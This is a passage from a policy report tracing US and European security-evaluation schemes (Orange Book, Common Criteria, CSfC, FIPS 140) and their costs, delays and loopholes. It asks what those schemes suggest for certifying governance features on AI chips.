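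Most evaluators were NSA employees or came from a small group of federally funded research organisations. Some evaluations also included staff from cooperating governments' evaluation bodies.

The vendor paid no fee for an evaluation, but it did pay for travel, for training the evaluators, for the time its developers spent answering questions, and for any changes the product needed. Smith's 2000 survey, *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, reports one vendor's informal estimate that a B1 evaluation in the mid-1990s had cost $2.5 million.

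In 1996 the programme expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about a year after the readiness review, and higher classes to take longer. Earlier evaluations had been slower, partly because vendors were fixing their documents and tests during the evaluation. The programme advised vendors to schedule the readiness review about eight months before releasing a C2 or B1 product. An evaluation that went to plan would therefore finish about four months after the release, or later if no evaluators were free at the start.

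The NSA let vendors do most of the evaluation work for new versions of rated products. An analyst at the company examined the security effects of each change and presented them to an NSA review board, which could recommend extending the rating to the new version. A similar arrangement might suit AI chip firmware, but it would require trusting the manufacturer's analyst, at least between full evaluations.

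### Disputed rules and few products

Vendors who had helped to shape the Orange Book were repeatedly surprised by what it required, according to Lipner, who reviewed it before publication and later led secure development at Microsoft. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframe data, as a candidate for C2, but RACF received only C1 in 1984. According to discussions at the time, this was because RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the necessary control would slow the system too much, although a competing product had it and reached C2.

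RACF's problem was visible in the text of the criteria, but other disputes arose because the people who applied the Orange Book hadn't written it. Vendors and evaluators argued on a shared online forum about which objects inside an operating system needed access controls and how far to audit machine-room operators. In 1988 one contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even for C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required little, saying they couldn't understand the products without them. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own developers didn't use.

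Expert evaluators with the final say can pursue a weakness that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria, but they can also surprise a vendor late in a project.

The programme completed few evaluations. Lipner's yearly totals for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76, about five a year, and 28 of those were in 1994 and 1995. About four in five were at C2 or B1, and some covered new versions of products that already had a rating.

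Smith attributes the low numbers partly to the NSA's limited staff. Lipner considers a lack of customers more important for the higher classes. The computer maker Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a consulting company. Businesses had no use for classification labels, and in a Navy experiment, a labelled email system proved almost unusable. Both explanations can be right, since a shortage of evaluators would mainly have limited evaluations in the classes that vendors wanted.

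Demand for C2 products grew after 1987, when a new policy required agencies that handled national security information to use them. Demand for certified governance features in AI chips would depend even more on a legal requirement, because the features restrict the people who buy the chips.

### Europe's laboratories and the American handover

In the late 1980s, European governments wrote their own criteria, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), and used commercial laboratories to apply them. So for several years, vendors could choose between evaluation by NSA staff in the United States and evaluation by private laboratories abroad.

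Smith compared the results using official American, British and Australian lists, which contained 242 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1999. The average was three a year in the 1980s, more than ten from 1990 to 1993, and 30 from 1994 onwards. ITSEC accounted for most of the growth. After 1996, less than a quarter of all evaluations took place in the United States, although American companies arguably dominated the industry.

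The two systems ran at the same time, so this comparison avoids some of the problems of comparing the 1980s with the 2000s, but it still does not isolate the effect of using laboratories. ITSEC let vendors choose which functions to have evaluated, so they did not have to redesign existing products. The British government also enforced its rule that agencies buy evaluated products, while the American government did not. Smith gives $1 million as the usual estimate for an ITSEC evaluation roughly comparable to the B1 evaluation that cost $2.5 million. If both figures are about right, vendors paid less when they had to hire a laboratory than when the NSA evaluated their products for free. However, the $2.5 million figure is a single informal estimate and may include the cost of building functions that ITSEC would not have required.

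The NSA and NIST began their own move to commercial laboratories with the Trust Technology Assessment Program. The program was meant to accredit private laboratories to evaluate products at B1 and below, with vendors paying a fee, and later to switch to a new international standard. In 1997 the two agencies formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which built a national scheme around that standard. According to *Information Assurance*, GAO's 2006 audit of the partnership, one of NIAP's aims was to develop a US commercial security testing industry.

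Michael Jacobs, the NSA's head of information systems security, told Robinson around 2000, in *Security Product Trust Demands Laboratory Test and Evaluation*, that the NSA still evaluated products for the higher levels itself, while eight commercial laboratories evaluated unclassified products. The NSA might once have spent up to ten years developing an encryption device "down to the most minute level". Jacobs said that the new products and evaluation methods did not inspire the same confidence, and that customers should not take a certificate as an NSA guarantee.

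Jacobs was comparing commercial goods with equipment that the NSA had designed and owned, so the laboratories were not the only cause of the gap. The handover offers little evidence on whether private laboratories can replace the NSA at the levels that matter against a state attacker, because US laboratories mostly did not attempt evaluations at those levels.

### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

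The new standard, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. In October 1998, five countries agreed to accept one another's certificates up to the fourth of the standard's seven levels, and by 2006 the arrangement had 22 members. A vendor could pay for one evaluation and sell the product as certified in every member country.

The Orange Book prescribed a product's functions. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor instead describes the product's security functions in a document called a security target, which also states the environment in which the product will operate and the level of evaluation the vendor wants. The laboratory checks the product against this document, so a certificate means that the product met the claims in its security target. CNSS warned that a product on the certified list was not necessarily secure, and urged buyers to read the security targets.

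A protection profile limits the vendor's freedom. It is a published set of security requirements for one class of product, such as firewalls or smart cards, and can be written by a government agency or another group of customers. A vendor can claim in its security target that its product conforms to a profile, which lets buyers compare conforming products. Some profiles are more demanding than others. Two vendors that GAO visited had used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which addressed only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security, so a product could meet it in full and still be easy for a professional attacker to breach.

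The seven evaluation assurance levels describe how thoroughly evaluators examine a product. The table below combines GAO's summary of the levels, Smith's rough Orange Book equivalents, and a count from Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) of 186 products certified under the American scheme.

| Level | What the evaluation involves | Rough Orange Book equivalent | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests against a specification, where threats are not serious | None | 5 |
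| 2 | Tests of the product's structure, for low to moderate assurance | C1 | 90 |
| 3 | Checks on some of the vendor's tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious weaknesses | C2 | 33 |
| 4 | An independent search for obvious weaknesses | B1 | 53 |
| 5 | A search for weaknesses that must ensure resistance to attackers with moderate attack potential | B2 | 3 |
| 6 | An independent search that must ensure resistance to attackers with high attack potential | B3 | 0 |
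| 7 | A formal design, and independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results | A1 | 2 |

All but five of the 186 products were at level 4 or below, where nobody had to show that a product could withstand even an attacker of moderate ability. About half were at levels 1 and 2. Experts disagree about how the levels compare with the NSA's older ratings, but on Smith's scale levels 1 and 2 correspond to C1 or less, which the NSA's old programme had generally refused to evaluate.

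### Vendor, laboratory and validator

The vendor chooses an accredited laboratory, negotiates the price, and supplies the security target and extensive documentation on the product's design and development. The laboratory analyses the documents, tests the product and writes an evaluation report. Validators, who are officials or contractors working for NIAP, review the laboratory's results as the work proceeds. If the validators accept the results, NIAP issues a certificate and a public validation report. The laboratory's own report stays confidential, unlike the final reports of the old NSA programme.

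NIST accredits the laboratories. An applicant pays a fee, undergoes an on-site inspection and takes a proficiency test, which includes a first evaluation under NIAP's supervision. NIST then reviews each accredited laboratory every year. Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent and follows the standards, but does not guarantee the quality of any particular evaluation. The validators are therefore important, because they are the only people outside the vendor and its laboratory who follow the work in detail.

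Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty that this secrecy was the scheme's basic flaw because customers could not confirm a laboratory's results. He also said vendors were leaving evaluators who would not give them what they wanted. This was an effect of the payment arrangements, which a later section compares across schemes.

The laboratories did test products against their security targets, so Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, exaggerated when he said, "You are testing the paperwork." But Route Fifty reported that evaluations up to level 4 did not require reviewing the software itself, and Shapiro complained that even the higher levels did not require searching the code for bugs. An evaluator could confirm that an AI chip's location check followed its specification and still miss a programming error that let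 the owner forge the chip's replies.

Evaluation under NIAP also started later in a product's life than it does for Type 1 equipment. Vendors wanted to begin with a more general security target, before settling the details, but NIAP's director, Audrey Dale of the NSA, said the partnership did not want to evaluate a product still in development. A late start mainly causes delay for software, but by then a flaw in a chip's silicon may be too expensive to correct.

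### The 2006 audit

GAO examined the scheme between May 2005 and February 2006, when it had ten accredited laboratories. The number of certified products had risen from about 20 in January 2002 to 127, an increase of about 26 a year, which was roughly five times the old NSA programme's average output. Another 142 products were in evaluation. The laboratories had increased throughput, although the new purchasing rule and the lower levels of evaluation must account for some of the difference.

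NIAP officials told the auditors that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed products. Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought certified products, 15 reported benefits, most often help in choosing what to buy.

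The evaluations did some good, but nobody could tell how much because NIAP had not collected data on the flaws that laboratories found and the changes vendors made. Its officials said that nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors made this difficult. Even a reliable count of fixes would not have shown how many flaws the evaluators had missed. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, which it could have done without revealing any vendor's secrets. The Department of Defense agreed and said that NIAP had begun to collect monthly data from the laboratories. A regulator of AI chips could avoid this lack of data by making such reporting a condition of laboratory accreditation from the start.

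The audit also found a bottleneck among the validators. NIAP lost about four government validators and six contractors in the 2005 fiscal year. Many others were close to retirement, and the job did not attract recent graduates. New validators needed 12 to 24 months of training to become proficient. Five to seven products entered evaluation each month, far more than the scheme had been completing on average. Private laboratories had multiplied the number of evaluators, but the government still had too few experts of its own to check their work.

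One reason was that NIST had largely withdrawn. From 2002, it moved its staff to other duties under a new federal security law, and by 2007 its only role was accrediting the laboratories. Dale told Route Fifty that the NSA was "pretty much running the whole program". Companies had found NIST easier to work with, and one vendor's representative complained that they were losing their influence. As its resources shrank, NIAP narrowed the range of products it would evaluate and concentrated on the government's needs.

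The number of products in evaluation was still about 140 in August 2006 (Dale 2006, *U.S. Common Criteria Evaluation & Validation Scheme (CCEVS) Update*). By January 2009 it had fallen to 81, including protection profiles (NIAP, *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation*). NIAP by then required vendors to supply detailed letters of interest that identified customers in the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies, which may explain some of the drop. It was also preparing to charge fees for its own work. The scheme was meant to open evaluation to the market, but it ended up rationing evaluation by government need, much as the NSA's programme had done.

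### How a vendor could drop a flawed function

When a laboratory finds a flaw in one of a product's security functions, the vendor can fix it and continue. GAO found that the vendor could instead remove the function from the evaluation and still receive a certificate for the rest, provided it fixed any flaws in the remaining functions.

This follows from how the Common Criteria define success. The laboratory checks whether the product meets the claims in its security target, which the vendor writes. If the vendor deletes the claim about a flawed function, the laboratory has nothing to check that function against. The flawed function can stay in the product, and buyers will learn that it wasn't certified only if they compare the security target with the product's advertised features. GAO did not report how often vendors did this.

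Leaving a function out of an evaluation can be reasonable, because a narrower scope costs less and vendors sometimes paid to evaluate functions that no agency needed. For AI chips, however, this freedom would be a serious loophole. A manufacturer whose location check failed could drop it from the security target, obtain a certificate for secure boot and attestation, and truthfully advertise a certified chip. To prevent this, the regulator would have to write a protection profile that includes the location check and refuse any certificate that does not conform to it. That would restore the Orange Book's fixed list of functions, at least for the features the regulator cares about.

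### Cost and delay under the laboratories

Estimates of what an evaluation cost after the handover vary widely. GAO collected figures from laboratories for levels 2 to 4, and charted them on scales that end at $350,000 and 25 months, so none of the evaluations in its sample can have exceeded those values. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of undated lecture slides, gives these ranges without naming a source:

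| Level | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| 4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |

The upper cost for level 4 is more than twice the top of GAO's scale, possibly because the two figures cover different expenses or different years. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) cites studies that put a typical evaluation at two years and $250,000.

These figures are not directly comparable with the much higher estimate of $2.5 million for an NSA evaluation at B1, because GAO's figures are the prices that vendors negotiated with laboratories. The NSA charged no fee, so the older estimate must consist of the vendor's other expenses. Vendors still had many of these expenses under the new scheme. Laboratory officials said that a vendor needed about six months on average to complete the documents before testing could start.

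Durations are hard to compare for a similar reason. Vendors counted from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, while laboratories counted from signing the contract to the end of testing. The NSA estimated about a year for a C2 or B1 product, but counted only from after the readiness review, when the documents were already in order. There is no good evidence that the laboratories finished a comparable product sooner. Some evaluations were very slow even at low levels. NIAP's 2009 list includes a workplace collaboration product that entered a level 2 evaluation in June 2005, with completion expected in August 2008.

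Because of these delays, customers often had to choose between a certified product and a current one. Ten of the 18 agencies that bought certified products told GAO that the listed products were not the latest versions. NIAP tried to reduce the problem by letting vendors submit only the changes in a new version. Vendors could also start an evaluation before a product's public release, as one had done.

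The handover improved throughput much more clearly than speed. More laboratories could work on more products at once, but each product still needed a long examination and then review by a small group of validators.

### From broad examination to fixed tests

According to Lipner, researchers who looked for vulnerabilities in commercial products showed that certified products withstood attack no better than others. This is a serious criticism of evaluation by both NSA staff and commercial laboratories, since both had relied heavily on design documents and neither had focused on attacking the products. However, the criticism is based on what outsiders happened to find, not on a controlled comparison of similar products.

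From about 2005, some national schemes began to look for alternatives. They eventually concluded that the detailed examinations, and the design documents these required, had brought no benefit. They turned instead to protection profiles that specify a narrow set of security functions and the exact tests for each. In early 2014, NIAP announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, once the core of the Orange Book programme, did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and that it would evaluate them only through tightly specified functional tests.

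Fixed tests should save time because vendors write fewer documents, laboratories can plan the work in advance, and validators can check results against a known list. Two laboratories should also reach the same verdict, so a vendor has less to gain from looking for a lenient laboratory. If conformance to the profile is compulsory, the vendor can't drop a function that fails.

Evaluations based on a fixed list are less thorough, because evaluators have less reason to study the whole design or pursue an unexpected weakness. For an AI chip, such a list would cover functional testing, but passing it could not establish that a hostile holder would fail to extract the key.

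A profile can also require adversarial testing, as European schemes for secure chips do (described in a later section), but someone has to decide which attacks the evaluators must try. The NSA wrote many of the American profiles. Because profiles are public, the agency would be reluctant to include a test that revealed an attack method it wanted to keep secret.

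## Commercial Solutions for Classified: two commercial layers in place of one Type 1 device

Commercial laboratories increased the number of certified products, but few of those products had to withstand a capable attacker. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme nevertheless lets agencies protect classified data with such products if they use two at once. Two independent layers of commercial encryption replace a single Type 1 encryptor, so an attacker who gets through one layer still has to get through the other.

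The programme exists because government users wanted current phones, laptops and network equipment sooner than Type 1 development could supply them. In 2012 the NSA promised solutions that agencies could field "in months, not years". NSA policy now makes CSfC the first option to consider, but CSfC has not replaced Type 1. The NSA still supports agencies that already use government-designed equipment or have needs that only such equipment can meet.

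Suppose two offices exchange secret files over the internet. At the first office, an inner gateway encrypts each file and an outer gateway encrypts it again. At the second office, an outer gateway removes the outer layer, then an inner gateway removes the inner one. An eavesdropper on the internet sees only data that both gateways have encrypted. On a laptop, the two layers can be a drive that encrypts everything on it and a program that encrypts individual files.

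### Published designs and listed products

The NSA publishes general designs for these systems, called capability packages, which specify how to arrange and configure the two layers without naming particular products. Its *Capability Packages* page has designs for mobile devices, campus wireless networks, stored data, links between sites and, since July 2024, portable networks near the battlefield. To produce a design, the NSA builds a working example, tests its security, assesses the risk, publishes a draft for comment and then assesses the risk again. The design is public, but its risk assessment is classified. Because each design is general, a few NSA experts can examine it once for many agencies to use.

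Agencies build the design from products on an approved list. To get a product listed, the vendor first obtains a NIAP certificate showing that the product conforms to a protection profile. For some kinds of product, the NSA also makes mandatory some requirements that the profile leaves optional, so a vendor can't drop a function that fails one of them. The vendor then signs an agreement with the NSA to fix vulnerabilities promptly. According to the NSA's *CSfC Components List*, the agency also considers the vendor's past willingness to fix flaws, its supply chain and any foreign ownership or influence. The NSA can therefore reject a product that passed every laboratory test.

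In September 2026 the list had 119 entries, though many products appear under several headings. Nine categories, including web browsers and authentication servers, were empty. *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, an NSA briefing by Dunker and Green, says that products stay on the list for two to three years. After that, under the NSA's *Archived Components List*, they cannot be used in new registrations, and existing users have two years to replace them.

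The NSA recommends, but doesn't require, that agencies hire a "trusted integrator" to assemble the system. Its *Trusted Integrator List* names about 100 companies and government units. An integrator must have at least one team member with a clearance as high as the data requires. It must also have access to a secure facility where it can read classified risk assessments and, if necessary, test for classified vulnerabilities. This partly makes up for what public protection profiles have to leave out. Integrators have to leave the products largely as they are, because even configuring one differently from the evaluated version may invalidate its certificate.

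### Registration and renewal

Before using the system to protect classified data, the agency must register it. According to the NSA's *Solution Registration* page, the agency first discusses the design with the programme office, then submits network diagrams, a completed checklist and a description of how it will use the system. An NSA reviewer compares these with the capability package. If the system deviates from the package, two technical boards consider the added risk and NSA leaders decide whether to accept it.

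The agency's authorising official, who formally accepts the risk of operating the system, then signs the registration, and the NSA acknowledges it for one year. The NSA takes responsibility for the risk in the published design, while the official must make sure the installed system matches it. The renewal package is due nine months after the acknowledgement, three months before the registration expires. Permission for a deviation also lasts a year, and the NSA may refuse to renew it.

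### Numbers and delays

The NSA gives no typical time for registration and says that it varies case by case. A NIAP evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180. That limit is far below the longest durations in GAO's 2006 audit, as one would expect after the move to fixed tests. Neither the NSA nor NIAP charges for overseeing the evaluation.

Getting onto the NSA's list can take longer than the evaluation. Shift5 (2026), which sells software for defence and transport systems, announced its listing on June 30, 2026, eight months after the certification date on the NSA's list. The listing may have come somewhat earlier.

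The most recent public count of registered systems appears to date from 2020. Davis (2020), in *Is the CSfC Program Growing?*, a Curtiss-Wright blog post that uses NSA data, reports 51 approved systems in February 2020, up from 20 a year earlier. Davis calls this a 255% increase, but it is 155%. Another 45 systems were being processed at both dates. If no registrations lapsed in between, the NSA approved 31 systems that year while about 45 were waiting, which implies an average wait of 45/31 years, or about 17 months. If some did lapse, the NSA approved more than 31 systems and the average wait was shorter, so 17 months is closer to an upper limit.

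Revisions to the designs can also fall behind schedule. Dunker and Green say the goal is to revise them every 18 to 24 months, but in June 2026 the approved design for stored data was still the version from November 2020. The NSA's *Capability Package Annex Schedule* had projected the next version for March 2025.

### The arithmetic of two layers

The case for CSfC rests on multiplying small probabilities. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody has published real ones. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Two fairly ordinary products would then protect as well as a single device that fails once in 400 cases.

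But the layers may also fail together. Suppose that one time in fifty, a shared cause defeats both, such as a bug in a software library that they have in common. If *s* is the chance of a shared cause and *p* the chance of a separate flaw in each layer, the chance that both fail is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*² = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0225

or a little over 2%. That is nine times the figure for independent layers. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

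| Separate flaw in each layer | Shared cause | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0.25% |
| 5% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 1.2% |

Halving the shared risk nearly halves the total risk, while making each layer five times better hardly reduces it. The shared risk also determines how reliable a single, deeply evaluated Type 1 device must be to beat the two layers. The device would have to fail less than 0.25% of the time if the layers were fully independent, but less than 2.2% would be enough with the 2% shared risk.

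The formula leaves out time, which mostly favours the defender. An attacker needs both flaws at once, so either vendor can block the attack by fixing its flaw quickly. Operators can also monitor the network between the two layers, and may notice that the outer layer has failed before the attacker gets through the inner one. However, a state attacker can pay specialists to search both products for flaws, which raises both 5% figures.

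### Keeping the layers different

The NSA's main defence against shared causes of failure is its diversity rule. Customers usually meet it by buying the two layers from different manufacturers. The NSA now also accepts two layers from one manufacturer, which must document how the products differ in cryptographic hardware, operating system, cryptographic libraries and development teams. The code bases must be significantly different, and the supply-chain risk must be no greater than with two manufacturers. By September 2026 the NSA had approved five such pairs, three of them from Samsung.

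The rule narrows agencies' choices in concentrated parts of the market. Of the 24 entries for VPN gateways, which create encrypted tunnels between sites, 15 were Cisco products, and none of the five approved pairs came from Cisco. An agency that chose a Cisco gateway for one layer would normally have to choose the second from the other nine entries.

Products from different manufacturers can share a weakness, for example if both use the same open-source library, yet the NSA accepts a difference in manufacturer as sufficient. The published rule also doesn't cover the evaluators. In each of the five approved pairs, the same laboratory evaluated both layers, so if its staff missed an attack on one product, they could easily have missed it on the other.

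### Quantum computers as a shared cause

Both layers also use algorithms from the same NSA-approved suite. A quantum computer that broke the suite's older public-key methods could open both tunnels, even if their code differs. Agencies can already reduce this risk with pre-shared keys, secrets that both ends hold in advance and that don't depend on the vulnerable mathematics. But someone has to generate and distribute those keys securely, which brings back some of the administrative work of Type 1.

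The NSA's April 2025 guidance on using post-quantum algorithms in its CSfC designs was still a draft in June 2026. That month, an executive order sped up the government's move to the new algorithms. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gave federal agencies instructions for carrying it out. According to *CNSA compliance to be mandatory starting in 2027*, an article by the testing laboratory atsec, the order requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031.

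NIAP will therefore require the NSA's post-quantum suite in evaluations from 2027, two years earlier than planned. Stern had said in March that the NSA would rewrite all its own protection profiles by the end of 2026. Products normally stay on the CSfC list for two to three years, so one certified under the old rules in late 2026 could remain there until 2029 unless the NSA removes it early.

The change will not make the layers independent. If both adopt the same new algorithm and mathematicians find a weakness in it, both will fail. That may be unlikely, but in the example above even a 1% chance would add more to the risk of both layers failing than all the separate flaws combined.

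### Two checks on an AI chip

A regulator could apply the same idea to the location of AI chips by combining a signal-delay test with physical inspection. An owner who moves a key from a chip in Shanghai to a cheap device in Kuala Lumpur can pass the delay test, but an inspector in Kuala Lumpur would find the device instead of the chip. An owner who bribes the inspector still has to pass the delay test. These two checks have much less in common than two pieces of software on the same chip.

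The two checks could still fail together if the regulator designed them badly. If the inspector identifies a chip by asking it to sign a message, an owner who has extracted the chip's key can put it in a fake and defeat both checks with one attack. The inspector should instead identify the chip by something that doesn't depend on the key, such as hard-to-copy physical markings or a fingerprint of the hardware. Both checks may also rely on the same register of chips, and a chip missing from it would escape both.

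Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If 5% of the chips at a large site were missing or fake, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. This assumes that the inspectors choose the sample themselves and can recognise a fake. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because an inspection only covers the day of the visit, whereas both layers of encryption protect every message. If inspectors come once a year, the owner can move the chips the week after a visit, leaving the delay test as the only protection until the next one.

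For declared data centres that admit inspectors at short notice, the two checks could probably replace some of the deep evaluation that a delay test would need on its own. They could not do so where a state refuses inspections, so the chip's own protection has to hold there. It also has to hold when a licence is meant to stop a smuggled chip from working, because inspection adds little when nobody knows where the chip is.

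Two layers inside one chip, such as two circuits that each check the licence, could fail together because circuits on one die (a single piece of silicon) usually share a power supply, a clock, secure boot and a manufacturer. An attacker who disturbs the voltage at the right moment might make both circuits skip their checks. Someone who steals the manufacturer's signing key could replace the firmware of both. Even if the circuits use different device keys, both keys may be stored in the same kind of memory, so a laboratory that learns to read one can read the other.

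The NSA's designs allow both layers to run on a single device, as in the approved Samsung pairs, which combine a phone's built-in encryption with a separate file-encryption product. But those layers protect stored data while the phone is off or locked, for a user who wants them to work. The NSA warns that its design for stored data does not protect the device's integrity once it leaves the control of approved users, and it requires agencies to define when they will treat a device as lost. By that standard, an AI chip held by a hostile party would count as lost from the start.

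A second security chip from another manufacturer, with its own key and power supply, would remove several of these shared causes. The owner would still have physical access to both chips and could attack the connection between them, so evaluators would have to test the pair together as well as each chip separately.

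## FIPS 140 validation: commercial testing with a government reviewer

The products in a CSfC system store their keys and encrypt data in cryptographic modules. A module is a set of hardware, software or firmware with a defined boundary, such as a software library, an encrypted drive or one block of a larger chip. US agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified data must choose modules validated under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes unvalidated cryptography as providing "no protection", as if the data were not encrypted. The part of an AI chip that holds its device key would also be a cryptographic module, so a regulator could have it validated under this existing scheme.

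"Validation" is the programme's word for certification. Private laboratories test the modules, and reviewers from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security check the laboratories' reports. The programme began in 1995. Its current rules, FIPS 140-3, come from NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), which adopts an international standard.

### Four levels of protection

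FIPS 140-3 has four levels, and software can reach only the first two. The counts in this table are from *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from NIST and its industry partners.

| Level | Physical protection | Test requirements for a hardware module | Physical ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | 340 | 14 |
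| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | 427 | 27 |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, and a response when someone opens a cover or door | 455 | 69 |
| 4 | An envelope that detects intrusion and responds, and protection against induced faults | 475 | 78 |

At level 3, a module must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door. Ventilation holes must not let a probe reach the circuits. The module must also stay secure at abnormal temperatures and voltages. Its maker can meet this requirement with sensors that shut the module down or erase the keys, or with tests showing that such conditions do not compromise it.

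Level 4 makes the sensors compulsory. A detection envelope must surround the module, so that drilling through a wall triggers the same response as opening a door. A single chip has no box, so it needs a coating that sticks so hard that prying it off risks ruining the chip. The module must also resist fault injection, in which an attacker causes faults on purpose.

These requirements suit a small security chip better than a whole AI processor, which gives off hundreds of watts of heat and has to touch its cooler. Manufacturers can already have one block of a chip validated separately. Apple, for example, has submitted the key store in its processors for validation at level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security.

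### Conformity to a list

A module must meet every requirement that applies to it, and the laboratory checks these one by one. It reads the vendor's documents, inspects source code, operates the module and carries out physical tests. In one test described by Celi and colleagues, the tester enters a key in an authorised role, then checks that the module rejects the same key when it is entered in an unauthorised role.

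Some of the physical tests are small attacks, such as trying to remove a tamper seal without leaving a trace. But the testers are checking particular defences, and the standard does not require them to spend several weeks looking for any way in. It also doesn't rate the attack potential a module can withstand, so even a level 4 certificate doesn't show how much money or expertise an attacker would need to defeat the device.

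The largest gap for AI chips is in testing against non-invasive attacks, which extract secrets without opening the device. An attacker can record a chip's power consumption while it signs thousands of messages, then use statistics to recover the key. A location check would give a hostile holder many signatures to record, because the chip signs a reply to every challenge. The standard's section on non-invasive attacks requires testing of the defences at levels 3 and 4, but in April 2026 the programme was not yet enforcing that section. A vendor may still build in defences and have them tested, but a buyer can't infer this from the level on the certificate.

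*Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation from the testing company Lightship Security, advises vendors to choose the smallest usable module boundary. This is sensible for a vendor that wants a certificate quickly. But if the boundary surrounds only the key store of an AI chip, the validation does not cover the firmware that controls when the chip requests a signature or the circuit that stops the chip when its licence expires. An owner might bypass those parts without touching the key.

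Validation also does not imply that the maker is trusted. NIST's *Archived Notices* include a 2018 statement that the programme accepts modules from any country, even from companies that federal agencies may not buy from. The list of modules in process in November 2026 includes one from Hikvision, a Chinese camera manufacturer subject to such a ban.

### From vendor to certificate

The vendor first chooses an accredited laboratory, of which Lawlor counts 23 worldwide. The module needs two narrower approvals before it can pass. One covers its algorithms, which the laboratory checks by running the vendor's implementation on test inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct answers. NIST charges nothing for this approval. The other covers the module's source of randomness, and NIST charges $5,500 to review a new source.

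Testing the module itself takes two to four months at level 1, according to Lawlor. Each laboratory sets its own price, according to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016). After testing, the laboratory sends the government its evidence and a signed letter recommending validation.

NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the remaining steps. NIST collects its fee, and the submission may be returned for correction after a quick first check. The module then waits for reviewers, who read the evidence and send the laboratory a list of comments. The laboratory responds, running more tests if necessary, and this exchange can take several rounds. After a final review, NIST publishes the certificate, which normally lasts five years.

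In 2026 the review fee for a new module is $16,000 at level 1 and $19,000 at level 4, plus $3,000 to $4,000 if the report needs extra time. The level 1 fee has doubled since 2019. The small difference between levels makes sense if the reviewers mainly read reports and the laboratory handles the devices.

*The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* (Menting, 2025), a market analysis of hardware security modules (dedicated devices for storing keys), estimates that validation takes 18 to 30 months and costs $200,000 or more, including NIST's fees, the laboratory and consultants. NIST's $17,500 fee at level 3 would be less than a tenth of that total.

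A vendor that changes a validated module must submit the change for review unless it is very minor. NIST charges $2,500 to review a fix for a publicly known vulnerability and $5,500 for a larger update. An AI chip manufacturer could easily afford these fees but might not be able to wait for the reviews.

### Private laboratories and a small public staff

In September 2025, according to Lawlor, 236 modules were in the government's part of the process and 243 were in laboratories. Lawlor estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. As under NIAP's scheme, laboratories can add testers to meet demand, but every report goes to the same few government reviewers.

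Little's law, a basic result about queues, gives the resulting delay. If a queue is fairly stable, the average wait is

*W* = *L*/*λ*

where *L* is the number of modules in the queue and *λ* the number completed per month. Adding laboratories does nothing for *λ* if the reviewers are already busy. Suppose laboratories submit 25 modules a month and reviewers finish 21. The queue then grows by 48 a year, and each year adds more than two months to the wait.

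The calculation depends heavily on the period used to measure *λ*. Lawlor reports seven validations in August and September 2025 combined. At that pace, 236 modules would take 67 months, but two months is too short a sample for a forecast.

A longer period gives a more believable validation rate. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through validation, reports that only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation by the first half of 2024. In July 2026, FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use, gave the total as 614 "vendors", almost certainly meaning modules. That makes 595 completions in 26 to 28 months, or 21 to 23 a month. With 15 staff, that would be about three modules per person every two months. FedRAMP also counted 285 modules in review and 234 in laboratories.

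| Date | Modules in government process | Completed per month | Wait by Little's law | Reported or measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 236 | 3.5 (two-month sample) | 67 months | 13 to 15 months |
| July 2026 | 285 | 21 to 23 (average since 2024) | 12 to 14 months | 11 and 12 months (two modules) |
| November 2026 | 181 | At least 23 | Up to 8 months | None yet |

The two measured cases come from sec-certs, a project that tracks public certification data. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network module shows 341 days in the government process up to May 2026, including 250 before review began. For an Amazon module that reached the final stage in June, sec-certs records 377 days, including 329 before review. The initial review took 50 days for the Intel module and 25 for the Amazon module. Two modules are a tiny sample, but they agree with the calculation, and in both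 cases most of the delay was waiting.

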